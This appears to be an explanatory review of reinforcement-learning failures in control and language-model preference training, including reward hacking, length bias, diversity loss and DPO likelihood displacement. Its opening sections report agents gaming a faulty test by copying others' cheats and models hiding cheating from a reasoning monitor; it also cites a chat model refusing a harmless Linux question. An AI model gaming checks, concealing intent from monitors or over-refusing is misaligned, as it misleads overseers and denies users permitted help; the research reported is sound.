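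Such reports can't show how much one agent influenced another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents that shared exploits on a message board would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) controlled what agents saw across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, and agents could report the fault instead. With an empty record of earlier work, 4 of 68 agents cheated. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 did.

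Seeing another agent's work had an even larger effect. When a shared record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Even after an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejections. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

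The effect did not always carry over to new tasks. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

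Many of the experiments used a single model, and models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model's good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another.

Unlike the Atari agents, the agents in these experiments had fixed weights. In Atari, labelling an exploit as bad changed the reward, and further training removed the behaviour. In these experiments, a rejected cheat stayed in the record as an example of how to pass the test.

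Penalizing cheating during training can lead a model to hide it. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers used a monitor to detect cheating by reading a model's reasoning. Once they made the monitor part of the reward, agents trained under strong optimization kept cheating but no longer revealed their intention in their reasoning. As with the robot hand, the reward depended on what the evaluator could see.

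## Observed failures found in only one of the two

Some failures appear in only one setting because they need conditions that the other lacks. In control tasks, a robot can wear out its hardware, and a network that starts from random weights may never learn anything. In text, a language model can lose abilities it had before preference training began. Reward hacking appears in both games and text because both can rely on a learned reward.

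### What single-turn text training avoids

Physical exploration wears machines down. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues had up to 14 robot arms attempt more than 800,000 grasps over two months. By the end, the grippers had worn unevenly and differed visibly in shape. Single-turn text training can't do this kind of damage because the environment only appends tokens. A bad response uses some computing time, and the software can delete it. Once a model uses tools with lasting effects, such as a payment system, deleting the response no longer undoes the mistake.

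Simulation avoids the wear, but a policy can exploit any error in the simulation. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a network to predict what happens next in a video game where monsters throw fireballs, then trained a policy entirely inside those predictions. The policy found ways of moving that made the network predict no fireballs. It survived for about 2,090 time steps in the predicted game but only about 190 in the real one, slightly fewer than a policy that moved at random. Making the predictions more random made them harder to exploit and raised survival in the real game to about 1,090 steps. Policies can exploit hand-written simulators too. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiments, agents used a flaw in the simulated physics to push ramps out of the play area.

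A policy that writes one response cannot exploit errors in a learned dynamics model, because its dynamics are known exactly. The problem can return when training on conversations if a language model simulates the user, as in the REFUEL experiments. That language model is a learned dynamics model, and a policy could learn tricks that work on the simulated user but not on people.

Starting from a random policy also makes learning depend on luck. The policy has to stumble on good behaviour before a reward can reinforce it, and if that doesn't happen early, it may learn nothing. Irpan, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), ran one algorithm ten times on a pendulum task, changing only the random seed, and three of the runs failed to learn the task. A pretrained model depends much less on luck because it writes sensible text from the first batch. The difference is one of degree,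 since language models can also start too far from the goal. In experiments by Clay and colleagues, models that never produced the target film line before training did not learn it afterwards.

### Objective mismatch

When a control method plans with a learned dynamics model, the model is trained to predict accurately, but the goal is a high reward on the task, and more accurate predictions do not always lead to a higher reward. Researchers call this *objective mismatch*. For example, a model of CartPole might predict the cart's position to the millimetre but be slightly wrong about the pole near its tipping point. Its average error would be tiny, yet a policy that relied on it would let the pole fall.

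Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, argue that reward models have the same problem. Developers train a reward model to agree with human comparisons, and it typically agrees with held-out ones 60–75% of the time. They then assume that a policy that scores higher is better. Lambert and Calandra see three places where this assumption can fail: between the reward model and policy training, between the reward model and the final evaluation, and between policy training and the evaluation. One example is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. They suggest that reward models overvalue phrases such as safety warnings, which the policy then overuses.

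The comparison with dynamics models is useful but incomplete, because in control the environment still supplies a true reward. Engineers can therefore check whether a more accurate dynamics model leads to better behaviour. Lambert and Calandra point out that, because of this difference, many remedies from control won't transfer directly to preference learning.

Their paper contains no experiments, but later measurements support it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found little or no correlation between the quality of DPO models' own responses and how accurately the rewards implied by the models' log ratios ranked pairs of responses.

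### Loss of fluency

Broken text is rare in a reward model's training data, so odd wording may score well by chance. When it does, only the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards ordinary language. The summaries that Stiennon and colleagues published from a heavily overoptimized policy were long and full of strange phrases, though they still gave the rough gist of the posts.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that shows what the penalty contributes. They trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three kinds of task: general questions from the WebGPT project, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and dialogues with synthetic preferences. In one version, the reward depended only on how close a response came to a target length. The table gives the average length in tokens and how often automatic judges preferred the result to the starting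 model's response.

| Task | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 118 tokens, 56% | 167 tokens, 53% |
| Technical questions | 252 tokens, 59% | 248 tokens, 58% |
| Dialogue | 98 tokens, 64% | 163 tokens, 51% |

The reward ignored content, so only the penalty favoured sensible text. Removing the penalty lowered performance by 13 points on dialogue and by very little on the other tasks. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive, degenerate responses, which are unlikely under the reference policy. The evidence for this is indirect because the judges rated overall quality, not fluency.

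Drift still occurs when nothing in the reward discourages it. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the reasoning of R1-Zero, a base model trained with automatic checkers and no supervised fine-tuning, mixed languages and was hard to read. A reward for keeping to one language reduced the mixing but slightly lowered accuracy.

However, models trained without a KL penalty do not always drift. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested Olmo 3 models trained in a similar way with no KL penalty. Judges preferred these models' stories to the base model's about half the time, so training on other tasks had not noticeably damaged their writing.

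A policy that starts from random weights can't lose pretrained skills because it has none. This failure comes from starting with a pretrained policy rather than from language itself, so a robot that first learned from demonstrations could also lose what it had learned.

### Reward models that favour length

People often prefer a longer answer because it contains more information. A reward model can learn the shortcut that longer is better, and a policy can then raise its score just by writing more. Singhal and colleagues measured this on the same three tasks, with learned reward models. To separate length from other improvements, they grouped responses by length in 20-token ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each group.

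| Task | Correlation between reward and length | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Technical questions | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| Dialogue | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

On general questions, almost all of the gain came from writing longer answers. Models trained with the reward based only on length, with its KL penalty, won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons with the starting model, about the same as models trained with the learned rewards (58%, 58% and 63%).

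The automatic judges may favour length, but that can't fully explain the results. When the longest of eight responses from the starting model was selected, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time on general questions and 52% on dialogue, even though these responses were longer than those from training on length.

Balancing the training data did not solve the problem. On general questions, it reduced the correlation with length to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. This reward model had apparently learned mostly length. On dialogue, the correlation stayed at 0.62.

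Newer reward models can be biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) gave five reward models a choice between correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school maths problems. Each correct solution had a normal version of about 170 words and a padded one of about 480. An older model favoured the padded solutions. Several recent models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded.

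Correcting for length can also introduce another flaw in the policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed too much confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither of these problems appeared without the length penalty. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that creates a new bias, because the new bias may appear only in the trained policy's own responses. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out a new bias.

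The judges that researchers use to detect length bias also disagree. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded responses without improving them and measured each judge's preference for the longer version. Scores ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3, which favoured the longer version, to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which favoured the shorter one. All five judges still usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, so a judge that penalises padding does not necessarily penalise detail.

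The first control experiments avoided length bias by using clips of a standard length for each task, so neither labellers nor the reward model could favour longer ones. A language model's output determines when a response ends, so responses vary in length and the bias can arise. Control tasks in which the agent can prolong an episode could produce the same bias, so the difference between the two settings is one of degree. This bias is separate from the effect of dividing by length in GRPO, which can lengthen wrong answers even when the reward is exact.

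### Less variety

The training objective itself favours narrow output. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, but one's reward is 0.1 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller would choose that answer only 52.5% of the time. But with InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the best policy makes the higher-reward answer about 148 (e⁵) times as likely as the other. If these were the only two answers, it would choose the better one 99.3% of the time.

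This explains why reinforcement learning can reduce diversity, but other training stages may reduce it more. Karouzos and colleagues followed seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
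|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (trained to reason before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (trained to answer directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from supervised fine-tuning, especially in the Think line, whose training examples came from only two other models. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some variety from broader data before DPO reduced it again. Reinforcement learning had little effect on average, but it mostly used automatic checkers rather than a reward model trained on human preferences, so these results don't show how much variety the classic RLHF step removes. Karouzos and colleagues cite a study by Kirk and colleagues that found RLHF reduced variety both among responses to one prompt and across different prompts.

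Some of the loss of variety is desirable because wrong answers add variety too. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% on programming problems. The trade-off is clearer in stories, where judges preferred the Think and Instruct models' work to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but their 16 stories for each prompt amounted to about 2.6 distinct ones, compared with 6.9 for the base model.

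Larger models don't necessarily avoid this loss of variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that base models become more varied as they grow, but that the loss of variety from later training can also get worse. Control researchers have long rewarded policies for keeping their actions varied, but *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that doing so does not always fix the problem in language models.

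Policies for robots and games also become less varied as they learn, for the same mathematical reason. But a robot that needs to walk can manage with one good gait, and the variety it loses was only random movement. A pretrained model starts with many useful ways of answering, and different users want different ones, so preference learning has a new problem, the loss of a valuable starting distribution.

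### Falling probabilities under DPO

DPO often makes preferred responses less likely, even though it is meant to make them more likely. For a given pair, its loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. If the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 2 and that of the rejected one falls by 5, the gap grows by 3 and the loss decreases. Since all probabilities must sum to 1, other responses become more likely, including ones nobody has compared.

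Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement* and reproduce it with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never". On average over ten prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, while "Yes" became much more likely.

They explain this geometrically. A language model represents each token as a vector, and DPO pushes the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what they share, including the negative meaning. The remaining direction can point towards "Yes".

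The same effect can undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose responses the model represented most similarly prevented the drop more effectively than adding a supervised term to the loss.

Some decline is expected even when training goes well. Rafailov and colleagues use the identity

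E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] = −KL( π_ref ‖ π )

where the average is over responses from the reference policy. The right side is negative as soon as the two policies differ. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble its own samples and must on average become less likely. This can't be the full explanation, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had skipped fine-tuning.

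Rafailov and colleagues saw the same decline outside text when they used Contrastive Preference Learning to train a simulated robot to pick objects from a bin. The log ratios fell if the policy had first learned to imitate the data, and rose if it had not. The number of alternatives also matters. In any one state of CartPole, the probabilities of the two pushes sum to 1, so they can't both fall. In a language model, the probabilities of both responses in a pair can fall because an enormous number of other responses can gain probability.

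### Overoptimization without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports DPO overoptimization in Pythia models with one to seven billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts. With a weak KL penalty, most did best only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest was more resistant.

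The cause differs from that in ordinary RLHF because DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, which covers a tiny share of possible responses. As with Contrastive Preference Learning, many policies therefore fit the data equally well, including some that favour responses nobody has judged. An experiment showed this on a small decision tree with three actions at each step and a single comparison between two paths. Training made both paths less likely and gave substantial probability to some paths outside the comparison.

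Overoptimization and falling probabilities are related but distinct. Win rates at first improved while the preferred responses became less likely, and dropped only after those probabilities had fallen further. A developer who stopped training as soon as the probabilities began to fall would therefore miss some of the improvement in win rate.

Both problems persist in recent work. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for up to four passes through the data. Their alternative, SquaredPO, strengthens the penalty on a response as its probability falls, so the penalty is ten times as strong at a tenth of the original probability. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's summaries to those of the starting model.

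| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass under DPO, 99.63% became even less likely in every later pass, compared with only 4.21% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training but barely improved on the starting model, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the problem exists than that SquaredPO is a useful remedy.

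Direct methods have also overoptimized in control and image generation, so the failure does not require text.
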